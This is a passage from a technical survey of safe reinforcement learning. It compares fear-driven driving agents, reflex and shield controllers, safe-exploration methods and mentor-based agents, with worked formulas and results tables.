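It is also unclear how such an expert could have been good enough to teach SAGE. The two standard algorithms in the table collided in about 40% of the adversarial training scenes, while SAGE collided in 9.1%. Either the expert was far better than those two agents, perhaps because it trained for longer, or SAGE outperformed the expert it learned from. If the expert was better because it trained for longer, SAC should have received the same extra training.

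The methods also differed in how they treated a crash. The reward in this test deducts 1 point for a collision, equal to the reward for one unit of forward progress, and 10 points for leaving the road. SAGE replaces the value of any violation with a penalty large enough, under its assumptions, to make every unsafe path worse than every safe one. Some of its advantage over SAC may come from that penalty.

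FNI-RL collided in 29.0% of the adversarial test scenes, against 43.8% for SAC. This is in one respect better evidence that fear helps than SAGE's result, because FNI-RL had no expert and its improvement cannot come from another driver's demonstrations. However, FNI-RL still differs from SAC in several ways at once, including the world model, the adversary and the constraint.

In a second test, agents practised one long simulated route for 1,000 episodes, then switched for 500 to another with a different layout and new kinds of vehicle, including buses, ambulances and fire engines. FNI-RL and the ordinary learner both had more collisions and red-light violations after the switch. SAGE's performance fell less and recovered faster. Its average fear and the number of handovers rose immediately after the switch, then fell as it adapted, which is consistent with its design.

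The expert in the second phase had already trained on the second route, which was new to SAGE. The result therefore shows that the agent can recognise when it needs help and learn from it, but not that it could cope with a road that no one had driven before.

In the third test, run in the driving simulator CARLA, a pedestrian stepped out from in front of a parked lorry, which hid them until they were almost in the car's path. This test used a different kind of expert, one that had learned from people's driving and corrections, so SAGE's knowledge of this danger ultimately came from human drivers. SAGE's time to collision increased over training, while an ordinary learner continued to hit pedestrians.

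The world model also cannot predict the movement of a pedestrian that the car's sensor can't detect. The sensor returns only the nearest object in each of 36 directions, so a lorry can completely hide a person behind it. At best, the model can learn that a collision sometimes follows when the car passes a lorry in this way.

### Brain-SAD: switching to an emergency policy

SAGE needs someone else to take over. Brain-SAD has two policies of its own, one for ordinary traffic and one for emergencies, and uses predicted fear to choose between them. Rong and colleagues name the signals behind this choice after norepinephrine and serotonin, brain chemicals that they associate with nervousness and calmness:

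nervousness ← η₁ × nervousness + γ₁ × fear

calmness ← η₂ × calmness + γ₂ × (1 − fear)

The η values set how long each signal lasts, and the γ values set how strongly it responds to new input. The system weights the two signals, compares them, and uses the emergency policy when weighted nervousness is higher.

For example, with all four parameters at 0.5 and the signals weighted equally, a long period with fear at 0.1 leaves nervousness at 0.1 and calmness at 0.9. If fear then jumps to 0.9 and stays there, both signals equal 0.5 after one step. After two steps, nervousness is 0.7 and calmness is 0.3, so the emergency policy takes over. A false alarm lasting one step would not cause a switch, but a real danger would also have to last two steps to cause one.

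When the parameters match, as they do here, the two signals, despite their chemical names, amount to a simple smoothing rule that compares a running average of fear with a fixed threshold. Rong and colleagues let the system learn the parameters separately, so the signals can fade at different speeds.

#### The two policies

The ordinary policy proposes several actions, and the world model simulates a future for each. Brain-SAD then changes the probability of each action according to

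new probability ∝ old probability × exp[(Q − λΨ) / η]

Q is the expected reward, and Ψ combines the fear score with a separate estimate of long-term cost. The fear factor λ sets how much Ψ counts, and η limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. Suppose accelerating has a Q of 1.0 and a Ψ of 0.6, while waiting has a Q of 0.8 and a Ψ of 0.1. If λ is 1, η is 0.5 and both actions start at 50%, the probability of waiting rises to about 65%.

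Rong and colleagues present this as an advance on FNI-RL. They describe fear in FNI-RL as a fixed property of the current state with no direct link to the action. This criticism may be too strong, since they also write FNI-RL's fear as a function of both state and action. Brain-SAD's ensemble of simulators comes from FNI-RL.

The emergency policy depends much less on imagination. It looks for nearby vehicles that are closing in and calculates the braking that each one demands:

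b = −v² / (2(d − d_min))

Here v is the closing speed, d the distance and d_min the smallest acceptable gap. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second and a minimum gap of 4 metres, a vehicle 20 metres away requires braking of 2 m/s². At 8 metres, it requires 8 m/s², close to the limit for a car on a dry road. The system uses the highest required braking and picks the permitted action nearest to the one its network proposed.

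This limit, which Rong and colleagues call a "dynamic fear boundary", is a standard formula for stopping distance. Its value changes with the speeds and distances in traffic. The learned fear score determines when the emergency policy starts, and the formula determines how hard the car must brake.

#### Which parts prevented collisions

Rong and colleagues tested Brain-SAD at simulated junctions in SUMO. In Scene A, the car turned left across two streams of traffic. In Scene B, it drove straight across busier traffic, and another car could turn suddenly from the side. They removed parts of the system one at a time and measured the share of episodes that ended without a collision:

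| Version | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Both policies, no imagined futures for choosing between them | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Ordinary policy only | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| Ordinary policy only, no fear cost | 96.7% | 93.6% |
| Emergency policy only | 95.3% | 93.3% |
| Emergency policy only, no braking demand | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| Emergency policy only, no limits on actions | 86.7% | 82.0% |

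In Scene B, the full system and the ordinary policy alone each crashed about four times per round of 150 episodes. Switching between policies therefore did little for safety there. It mainly shortened the average journey, from 29.8 seconds to 22.3.

The fear cost made more difference within the ordinary policy. Removing it raised crashes in Scene B from about four per round to ten. This supports using predicted danger to choose actions. But replacing the fear cost with a plain collision cost, instead of removing it, would have tested whether the imagined futures added anything to an ordinary constraint.

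The hand-written limits on the emergency policy had the largest effect in these tests. Removing them raised the number of crashes from 10 to about 27 per round, so they contributed more to safety than the learned predictions did.

Brain-SAD also had the highest rate of collision-free episodes among 15 methods, although the margin was often small. In Scene B, it reached 97.6%, compared with 97.3% for Iso-Dream++, which separates imagined events that the car can control from those it can't. FNI-RL reached 96.7%, about one more crash per round than Brain-SAD. Brain-SAD's lead over both methods widened in Scene C, which had seven streams of traffic or sudden turns. It reached 97.1%, against 93.5% for FNI-RL and 94.4% for Iso-Dream++. SafeAuto, which uses a multimodal language model and a logical representation of traffic rules, was closest at 96.7%.

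These figures come from the training rounds, not from separate tests in unseen scenes. Rong and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods, some of which were designed for richer visual input than SUMO provides. Small differences in the ranking may reflect how well they adapted each method.

The timing of the sudden turns could also matter. In Scene B, the extra car appears at the 39th second, but Brain-SAD's journey took 22.3 seconds on average. If both times start from the beginning of the episode, Brain-SAD had usually finished before the car appeared. The same would apply in Scene C, where the sudden turns start at 43 seconds and Brain-SAD took 28.1 seconds on average. Iso-Dream++ took 47.3 seconds, so it would often still have been driving when the turns began.

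Even with its fear signal, Brain-SAD drove in a way that Rong and colleagues call "somewhat aggressive" but acceptable. Time to collision is the time before two vehicles would meet if they kept their current speeds. Brain-SAD's median was 1.0 seconds in Scene B, compared with 1.7 seconds for Hybrid-Driving, a system based on a language model. Brain-SAD also complied with the speed limit less often than several competitors. Although it rarely crashes in simulation, a one-second margin leaves little room for a slow sensor or a wet road.

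### Tests on a physical robot

After tests in simulation, SAGE's developers ran its final test on a small ground vehicle with a laser scanner. They built a full-scale copy of the vehicle and its surroundings in the simulator Gazebo, then ran physical trials in four indoor layouts. The safety cost was zero when the nearest object ahead was at least a metre away and rose to 1 at half a metre. Fear in this test therefore covered the risk of close approaches as well as collisions.

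Each method had 20 attempts per layout. Two of the competitors, HG-DAgger and Multi-Hug RL, also learn from human guidance, which makes this a fairer comparison than the Waymo test. The table gives the number of successful attempts:

| Method | Narrow gap | Large barrier | Obstacle crossing the path | Obstacle approaching, then cutting in | Total out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 13 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 47 |
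| Conventional planner (TEB) | 20 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 58 |
| Multi-Hug RL | 20 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 67 |
| HG-DAgger | 20 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 70 |
| SAGE | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Out of 80 attempts, HG-DAgger had 23 more successes than SAC, and SAGE had 10 more than HG-DAgger. Human guidance may therefore account for most of SAGE's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. The remaining gap is substantial and unlikely to be due to chance. It could come from fear-triggered handovers, the reinforcement learning that SAGE combines with imitation, or both.

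The conventional planner, which calculates a path without learning, also matched SAGE when the obstacles stood still. SAGE did better only when they moved, and the planner failed in more than half of those trials.

In the layout with the crossing obstacle, SAGE went through nine cycles of driving and further training. Early on, the obstacle raised the fear score above the threshold and the expert took over, usually stopping abruptly. The agent first learned to avoid the collision, then learned to pass behind the obstacle with less stopping. This is evidence that the method can improve on its expert's behaviour.

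The robot averaged less than half a metre per second, far below road speeds. Even if future trials resemble these, eighty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. SAGE's developers warn that its fear scores may be wrong when sensors fail or conditions are highly unusual. A damaged laser scanner, for example, could hide an obstacle from both the driving policy and the fear signal.

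## Hardwired reflexes beneath a learned policy

In the Brain-SAD tests, the hand-written limits on emergency actions prevented more crashes than the learned predictions did. Such limits are close to a reflex, a fixed rule that ties a sensor reading directly to an action. A reflex needs no training, so it can prevent even an agent's first crash, but the designer has to know the danger and the right response in advance.

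### Layers in Brooks's robot

The best-known design of this kind is the layered controller that MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks described in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). Each layer handles one kind of behaviour, and none of them learns. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching anything, the next makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can take over, or subsume, the role of a lower one.

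The lowest layer reads a ring of 12 sonar sensors and has two responses. If an object is directly ahead, a module called Collide sends a signal that stops the robot's forward motion. Another module treats every detected object as the source of a repulsive force that weakens with the square of its distance, and adds the forces together. If the total is large, the Runaway module turns the robot and drives it away. The robot needs both responses because halting alone would leave it in the path of a moving object, and fleeing alone could drive it into a wall.

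Higher layers mostly control lower ones. When the wandering layer issues a heading, its command replaces Runaway's for a fixed time. That command already accounts for the repulsive forces, so the robot still steers around obstacles. However, Brooks describes no way for a higher layer to suppress the halt signal, which makes it the closest thing in the design to a reflex that overrides a planner. A higher layer can suppress a lower one only by sending it messages, so if the higher layer stops working, the lower one takes over again.

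The robot ran for several hours without hitting anything, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow. Two people could also herd it through doorways by walking towards it, because anyone who knows a robot's fixed reflex can use it to steer the robot.

### Layers in the rat's defences

Vertebrates have a similar arrangement, according to Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999), in *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*. They divide the rat's defences into levels, which act in parallel:

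| Level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | Harmful contact, such as heat on a paw | Withdraws the limb |
| Hindbrain | A sudden sight or sound | Tenses the muscles (startle) |
| Midbrain and hypothalamus | Signs of a predator | Freezing, flight or fighting |
| Amygdala | Cues that the rat has learned to link with harm | The same defensive responses |
| Frontal cortex | Experience that a learned cue has become safe | Suppresses the response |

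Some of the lower levels work much like thresholds on a distance sensor. A wild rat typically freezes when a threat is more than 10 metres away, and flees at 5 to 10 metres if it has an escape route. Within half a metre it stops fleeing, and if the threat gets even closer, it attacks.

Mammals that have lost the brain above the hypothalamus defend themselves whenever a trigger appears, even if the response doesn't suit the situation. Much of what the higher levels add is the ability to hold these responses back. In one set of experiments, animals learned to fear a tone paired with shocks, then stopped responding to it over several weeks without shocks. After damage to the frontal cortex, the fear returned at full strength on the first trial. Deleting the orbitofrontal weights in Morén's model would have the same effect.

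Higher levels can strengthen a reflex as well. A frightened rat startles much more violently at a noise than a calm rat does. An engineer could copy this by letting a learned fear score increase the distance at which a fixed reflex triggers. The reflex would then stay in place even when the fear score is wrong.

Prescott and colleagues see a weakness in subsumption when many behaviours compete for the same muscles or motors. If each of n behaviours can inhibit every other, the system needs n(n − 1) connections, which is 90 for ten behaviours. A central switch needs only 2n, or 20. They argue that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as such a switch. In a robot, the switch would have to give defence priority even when its trigger is weak, because a strong signal from the planner could otherwise override the reflex.

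### A robot arm that withdraws from pain

Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, gave a robot arm the equivalent of the spinal reflex. They first modelled a soft skin two centimetres thick, filled with simulated nerve cells that respond to the depth, speed and pressure of a contact and to its repetition. Three thresholds on the pressure signal then divide contacts into four classes:

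- With no pain, the arm compensates for the push and continues its task.
- With light pain, it retracts smoothly and returns after the contact ends.
- With moderate pain, it retracts faster and farther, and takes longer to return.
- With severe pain, it abandons the task. The motors only support the arm's weight and damp its movement until a person intervenes, because further movement could make the damage worse.

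The arm's ordinary controller behaves like a spring that pulls each joint towards a target position:

torque = stiffness × (target − actual position) + damping + reflex torque + gravity support

The reflex changes three of these quantities. Pressure moves the target away from the contact, repeated contacts make the spring stiffer, and a deep or fast contact adds a direct push. The reflex therefore works through the controller the arm uses for its normal task, and the arm returns to that task as the changes fade.

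In the physical test, Kuehn and Haddadin replaced the simulated nerve cells with a commercial fingertip sensor on a KUKA arm. A person pressed the sensor with a finger, and the arm produced the response for each level of pain. They also touched the sensor lightly with a plastic cup of boiling water. A drop in the sensor's temperature signal made the arm move every joint by 5 degrees and wait four seconds.

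This shows that the mechanism works, but not how well it protects a robot. Kuehn and Haddadin give no reaction time or success rate, and they set the values for the hot-cup response by trial and error. The response is the same wherever the heat comes from, so it could press the arm into a cup on the other side. A contact reflex can limit damage only after something has touched the robot. In an interview with Lehner (2021), Haddadin called artificial pain "nothing more than a technical signal".

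### Which crashes a braking reflex can prevent

To prevent the contact itself, a reflex has to act at a distance. Consider a car that brakes fully whenever the gap to an obstacle falls below its stopping distance:

D = v·t + v² / (2b)

Here v is the speed, t the delay between detection and braking, and b the deceleration. At 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car travels 2.8 metres before the brakes act and 14 metres while braking. The total is 16.8 metres, so a designer might set the trigger at 17 metres.

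The reflex should bypass slower processing because any delay adds to the stopping distance. If the car first spent half a second running a large network, it would need 21 metres to stop. If the obstacle were 17 metres away, the car would hit it at about 7.5 metres per second.

Even with the short delay, the reflex prevents only some crashes. If the car has a distance x left when it detects the obstacle or the reflex triggers, its speed at impact is √(v² − 2b(x − v·t)):

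| Situation at 14 m/s | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Parked car in plain view, dry road | None; the car stops 0.2 m short |
| Pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead | 9.8 m/s |
| Parked car, wet road with a deceleration of only 4 m/s² | 9.1 m/s |
| Obstacle that the sensor does not detect | 14 m/s |

On the wet road, the reflex does what the designer specified, but the designer assumed the wrong deceleration. The car would have needed to start braking 27 metres away. Braking is also the wrong response to some dangers. For example, an oncoming car that has crossed into the lane would hit the car even if it had stopped.

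In the pedestrian's case, no trigger setting helps. The car can stop within 10 metres only if it is travelling below about 10.5 metres per second when the person appears, so it must already have slowed down for the parked vehicles that might hide someone. That decision has to come from the learned policy, or from a world model that predicts danger further ahead.

### Shields and backup controllers

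A shield extends the braking rule to tasks for which no one has a simple formula. The designer supplies a model of how each action changes the state and a formal rule that defines the unsafe states. A program can then mark the unsafe states and work backwards, marking any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. For a car approaching a wall, this procedure would recover the stopping distance without the formula.

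*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) places such a component, called a shield, in the learning loop in two ways. In the first, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In the second, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. The shield needs an abstraction of the world that covers everything relevant to safety, but not a full model.

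If outcomes are random, blocking every action that could possibly end badly may leave the agent with nothing to do. Newer shields therefore calculate the lowest achievable probability of disaster from each state:

v(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

The value v is 1 in unsafe states, P is the probability of each next state, and the shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. Suppose a step along a slippery cliff has a 10% chance of ending in lava, while a step away from the edge has none. A threshold of 5% blocks the first step, and a threshold of 20% permits it. The threshold limits the risk of each action but not the total risk over many actions, so an agent that takes a permitted 5% risk 20 times has only a 36% chance of surviving.

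*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates most of this work for small grid worlds. Its software builds the model and computes the shield once, before training. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal while an adversary tried to catch it. The software computed a shield against the adversary's worst possible behavior, and the agent learned the task quickly and kept avoiding capture. Shields don't always speed up learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found only a marginal improvement in a task where the shield rarely restricted the agent and the actions it blocked would seldom have led to harm.

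Computing a complete shield in advance is impractical for many machines. It is simpler to have a backup controller check at each step whether it could still bring the machine to safety after the proposed action, and take over immediately if it couldn't. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) describes two designs with different backups. One shuts off a drone's rotors and opens a parachute. A learned policy decides when to switch to this backup, much as SAGE's fear score triggers a handover, though a human overseer can also make that decision. The other design, for a robot arm working near people, avoided every collision in its tests but reached its goal only 65% of the time.

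### The fear field: a wider margin when predictions fail

A shield depends on the accuracy of its model. If a floor becomes slippery, for example, the shield may allow a move that ends in an accident. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues address this by widening the forbidden area whenever the model's predictions are wrong.

Their shield uses a small neural network to predict where each action will take the agent. After every step, it measures the distance between the predicted and actual positions:

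δ = |actual position − predicted position|

Every state within a distance δ of an unsafe state then belongs to the fear field, and the shield blocks moves into the field. Meanwhile, the system collects new data and retrains the network. It removes the fear field only after the predictions have matched reality for 800 steps in a row.

The test environment was a frozen lake of 10 by 10 tiles with 16 holes. Normally the robot moved one tile at a time, but for part of the test it slid one tile further. Suppose a hole lies two tiles ahead. The outdated network predicts that the robot will stop on the tile before the hole, but it would slide in. After one wrong prediction, δ is 1, exactly the size of the error, so the fear field includes the tile before the hole and the shield blocks the move. But the field has no width until a prediction has failed, so it can't prevent an accident on the first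 slide.

Across 50 trials of 700 episodes each, the probability of reaching an unsafe state was 0.772% for plain Q-learning, 0.0156% with a shield, and 0.00179% with a shield and a fear field. The shield alone reduced the probability about fiftyfold, and adding the fear field reduced it nearly a further ninefold. In 60% of the trials, the agent with the fear field never reached an unsafe state. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to retrained networks that were still inaccurate.

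The extra caution slowed the agent down after each change, because it had to find a new route. This is unsurprising, because a field of width 1 could cover as many as 64 of the 84 safe tiles, up to four around each hole. In two trials, the agent never recovered after the floor returned to normal. It kept ending up in an unsafe state, so it never collected the data that would have corrected the network.

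The lake was also fully predictable apart from the scheduled changes. In a world with random slips, predictions would keep failing and the field might never disappear, just as random outcomes keep ω high in Pavlovian avoidance learning. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues left randomness and a trial on a warehouse vehicle whose wheels lose grip to future work. *Towards robust shielded reinforcement learning through adaptive constraints and exploration* (Odriozola Olalde, Zamalloa and colleagues, 2025) presents the framework's later version, which combines the adaptive constraints with changes to exploration.

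Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) propose a more targeted remedy in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. Their system infers hidden properties such as friction from the agent's recent movements and adjusts the shield to match. They also train the policy to avoid unsafe regions, so that safety doesn't depend on the shield alone.

### Learning while something else takes over

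An override complicates learning because the agent proposes one action and experiences the result of another. Suppose that a Q-learner near an obstacle rates accelerating at 8, which is far too high, and braking at 5, which is correct. It proposes to accelerate, and the reflex brakes. The outcome is worth 5, and the learner can use it in different ways:

| What the learner does with the outcome | Accelerating | Braking | Choice without the reflex |
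|---|---|---|---|
| Credits it to braking | 8 | 5 | Accelerates |
| Credits it to accelerating | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Credits it to accelerating, minus a penalty of 10 | −5 | 5 | Brakes |

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, favour tying the reward to the action the shield carried out. This keeps the record accurate but never corrects the rating of the blocked action. The agent may never stop proposing to accelerate, and the reflex will have to block it each time. The learner must also leave blocked actions out of the maximum in the Q-learning update. Otherwise, the false 8 spreads to earlier states and makes approaching the obstacle look attractive.

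If the shield instead offers a list of safe actions, the agent always experiences the result of its own choice, so it is clear which action to credit for that result. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* uses a version of the PPO algorithm that works this way. But an agent that has never tried the blocked actions hasn't learned how to rate them, so its behaviour without the shield is unpredictable.

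Researchers disagree about whether to penalize an agent for proposing actions that get blocked. A penalty gives the agent a reason to stop proposing them, but Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues list Alshiekh and colleagues among those who consider it harmful. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues subtract 10 points when the shield blocks an action, 2 when the fear field does, and 100 when the agent falls into a hole. The smaller penalty makes sense for the fear field because the field often blocks safe moves, but the agent still has to unlearn those penalties once the field disappears.

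A policy can come to depend completely on its shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a Q-learner played the video game Snake with a shield that looked 15 steps ahead. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, while a learner trained without one won 54. The shielded learner's only input was the distance to the next apple, so it relied entirely on the shield to stay alive. Without the shield, it would head for apples and ignore everything else.

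In Brooks's design, the wandering layer likewise relies heavily on the lowest layer to avoid obstacles. He could accept this dependence because the lowest layer never changes and always runs. If a reflex might fail or someone might switch it off, the designer should measure how often it intervenes, as Saunders and colleagues did with their filter in Pong. Apart from false alarms, the intervention rate roughly indicates how often the policy would cause an accident on its own.

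### What the designer must know in advance

Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues assume that the designer knows every safe and unsafe state in advance, which they concede may not be possible for complex machines. The fear field can correct a mistake about how far the robot slides, but it would not reveal a hole missing from the map. A learned component can reduce the need for such knowledge. *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* replaces the override with a trained regulator that shrinks an action in proportion to the violations it predicts. However, a regulator that learns from the agent's own violations can't prevent the first one.

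A designer who knows the danger can also make the rule too strict. Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, point out that hard constraints can prevent collisions but also hinder exploration and lower the reward. For example, if a designer sets a car's braking trigger at 30 metres to allow for wet roads, the car can't pull up behind another at a junction without an emergency stop, unless the trigger also depends on speed.

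The fixed response may create a danger that the designer did not consider. Brooks's robot could safely stay stopped in a laboratory corridor, but a car with the same reflex that stops for an obstacle on a level crossing is in the path of the next train.

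## What an agent can know before its first disaster

Reflexes and shields can prevent a first accident because a designer already knows the danger. Without that knowledge, an agent has to infer what is dangerous from its own experience, and experience without accidents contains little information about rare accidents. Several theorems state this limit precisely. Others show that overcoming it usually requires someone the agent can ask.

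### What a clean record proves

Suppose that an agent has completed n trials without an accident, and that every trial carries the same independent risk p. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that still gives the record a 5% chance is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in this "rule of three" comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. After 300 safe trials, the true accident rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 safe trials.

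The agent is also likely to have the accident during such a long test. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one accident in 30,000 trials is 95%. In 300 trials, the same agent has a 97% chance of no accident, so a short clean record hardly distinguishes it from a perfectly safe one. A learning agent's policy also changes between trials, so the earlier trials are evidence about a policy it no longer follows.

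*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities, so it needs care when there are several hazards. If none of ten kinds of accident has happened in 300 trials, the ten limits add up to 10%, but the limit for an accident of any kind is still 1%.

When an agent has not yet seen a disaster, its risk estimate depends heavily on what the designer assumed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends using real prior information, partly because supposedly neutral assumptions can give conflicting results. After 300 safe trials, for example, one common neutral prior (the uniform) gives an expected risk of 0.33% and another (the Jeffreys prior) gives 0.17%. If the designer instead starts with knowledge equivalent to 10,000 trials and an expected risk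 of 1 in 10,000, the 300 safe trials only lower the estimate to 1 in 10,300.

### Why thorough exploration finds every trap

A trap is a state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can get. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two simple worlds to show that no algorithm can avoid every trap. In the first world, action A gives a reward of 1 per step, while action B leads to a state where the reward is always 0. In the second world, the effects of A and B are swapped.

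Before its first move, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. If it chooses A with probability q, it enters the trap with probability 1 − q in the first world and q in the second. The risk is therefore 50% or more in at least one of the worlds. A fear model trained on the agent's own crashes doesn't help, because it has no data yet.

Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable or that the agent restarts after each episode. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops both assumptions. It considers all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including ones that never repeat a state. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. The standard is lenient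 because an agent stuck in a trap meets it as long as no other policy would do better from there.

Even so, they prove that meeting the standard is usually fatal. With probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or becomes incapacitated, meaning that it stops getting recognisable opportunities to do so. (For a chess program this is normal, but an autopilot that could no longer crash a plane would have lost most of its abilities.) The proof has two steps:

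- The agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it tries some course of action ten times and then never again. In one computable environment, everything looks the same up to that point, but an eleventh try would bring maximum reward forever. An agent that never makes the eleventh try is not optimal there.
- Repeated risks add up. If a course of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a risk of 1%, it falls below 1% after 500 tries.

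The theorem assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximum reward indefinitely, because an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. It applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment. No practical Q-learner meets that standard, so the theorem is mainly a reason not to aim for that standard.

An agent that weighs the risks can reasonably stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the second button will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the start is worth 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 99%. Another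 try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up, although it might be missing the better button. Whether this caution protects the agent depends on its prior beliefs, which in a dangerous world would have to include the possibility that the first try is fatal.

### Exploring only where return is possible

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) lets an agent explore only if it can probably get back. Suppose someone recalls the agent to its starting point at a random moment. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then bring it back with probability at least δ, averaged over the agent's beliefs about the world. For a helicopter learning to fly, this means being able to land safely whenever the experiment ends.

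The return policy must be one the agent could choose given what it knows. Suppose the way back from a valley is equally likely to run north or west, and an agent that takes the wrong path can never leave it. A way back certainly exists, but an agent that doesn't know which path is right has only a 50% chance of getting home.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore estimate the chance of return pessimistically, subtracting a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what a move will do. They first find the best return policy, then the best exploration policy whose estimated chance of return is at least δ.

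They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover in an area of 2 by 1 kilometres. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. The table shows how much each explorer reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its terrain map over 15,000 steps:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 |
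| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The ordinary rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even a rover on the most cautious setting learned more than twice as much. Safety can help exploration, because a stranded rover learns nothing more. A rover that used only its average beliefs about each move, without the penalty for uncertainty, did as badly as the ordinary rover. When the required chance of staying safe was 100%, safe exploration was impossible.

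The rover started with a satellite height map accurate to about a quarter of a metre, knew which slopes it could climb, and could measure heights at a distance, so it could recognise a crater before driving into one. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that learning about places before visiting them is critical for safety. Their definition of safety covers only the agent's ability to return, so a delivery robot that injures a pedestrian and then drives home would count as safe unless its description of the world included the injury.

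*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives the agent less to start with, only a small set of states known to be safe. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, extends that set step by step and tries only actions it can already show to be safe. It also requires that the agent be able to return to states known to be safe, and it needs less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method. The Gaussian process in the title is a statistical model that predicts the safety of a new state from nearby ones, so the method works only if safety changes gradually between neighboring states.

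### Asking a mentor

In the two-button worlds, one piece of advice would solve the problem. Kosoy gives the agent an advisor who can act on its behalf. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, one of which is true.

The agent acts alone only if the advisor might choose the same action under every hypothesis the agent has not discarded. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does. Since the advisor never enters traps, acting alone is safe as long as the agent has not discarded the true hypothesis. Kosoy proves that as the planning horizon grows, the agent's average loss and the share of steps it delegates both approach zero. If the horizon grows 10,000-fold, the bound on the number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

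Cohen and colleagues extend the idea to environments that never repeat a state. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn a lot from watching. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

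Mentee explores as safely as its mentor, but it can still enter a trap while acting on a mistaken belief about where the reward is.

### Pessimism about events that have never happened

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that remaining danger. Its agent keeps a probability for each of many world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how the environment works. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%, then picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome across those models. The agent calls the mentor if the mentor seems likely to do clearly better than this worst case, or if the worst case is zero reward for every policy.

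They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help approaches zero. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened:

probability that the agent is the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / w

Here w is the prior probability of a "doomsday" model, which matches the real world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the doomsday model fits the observations as well as the true model does, so with a high enough β it stays among the models the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor.

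Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear model learns to penalise states that resemble those preceding past catastrophes, whereas the pessimistic agent avoids events because they have no precedent. Neither the designer nor the mentor has to describe the catastrophe or even recognise it, and the mentor only has to avoid causing it. Cohen and Hutter consider this an advantage over having a human watch and intervene, because people may avoid a complicated sequence of actions without realising that it would be dangerous.

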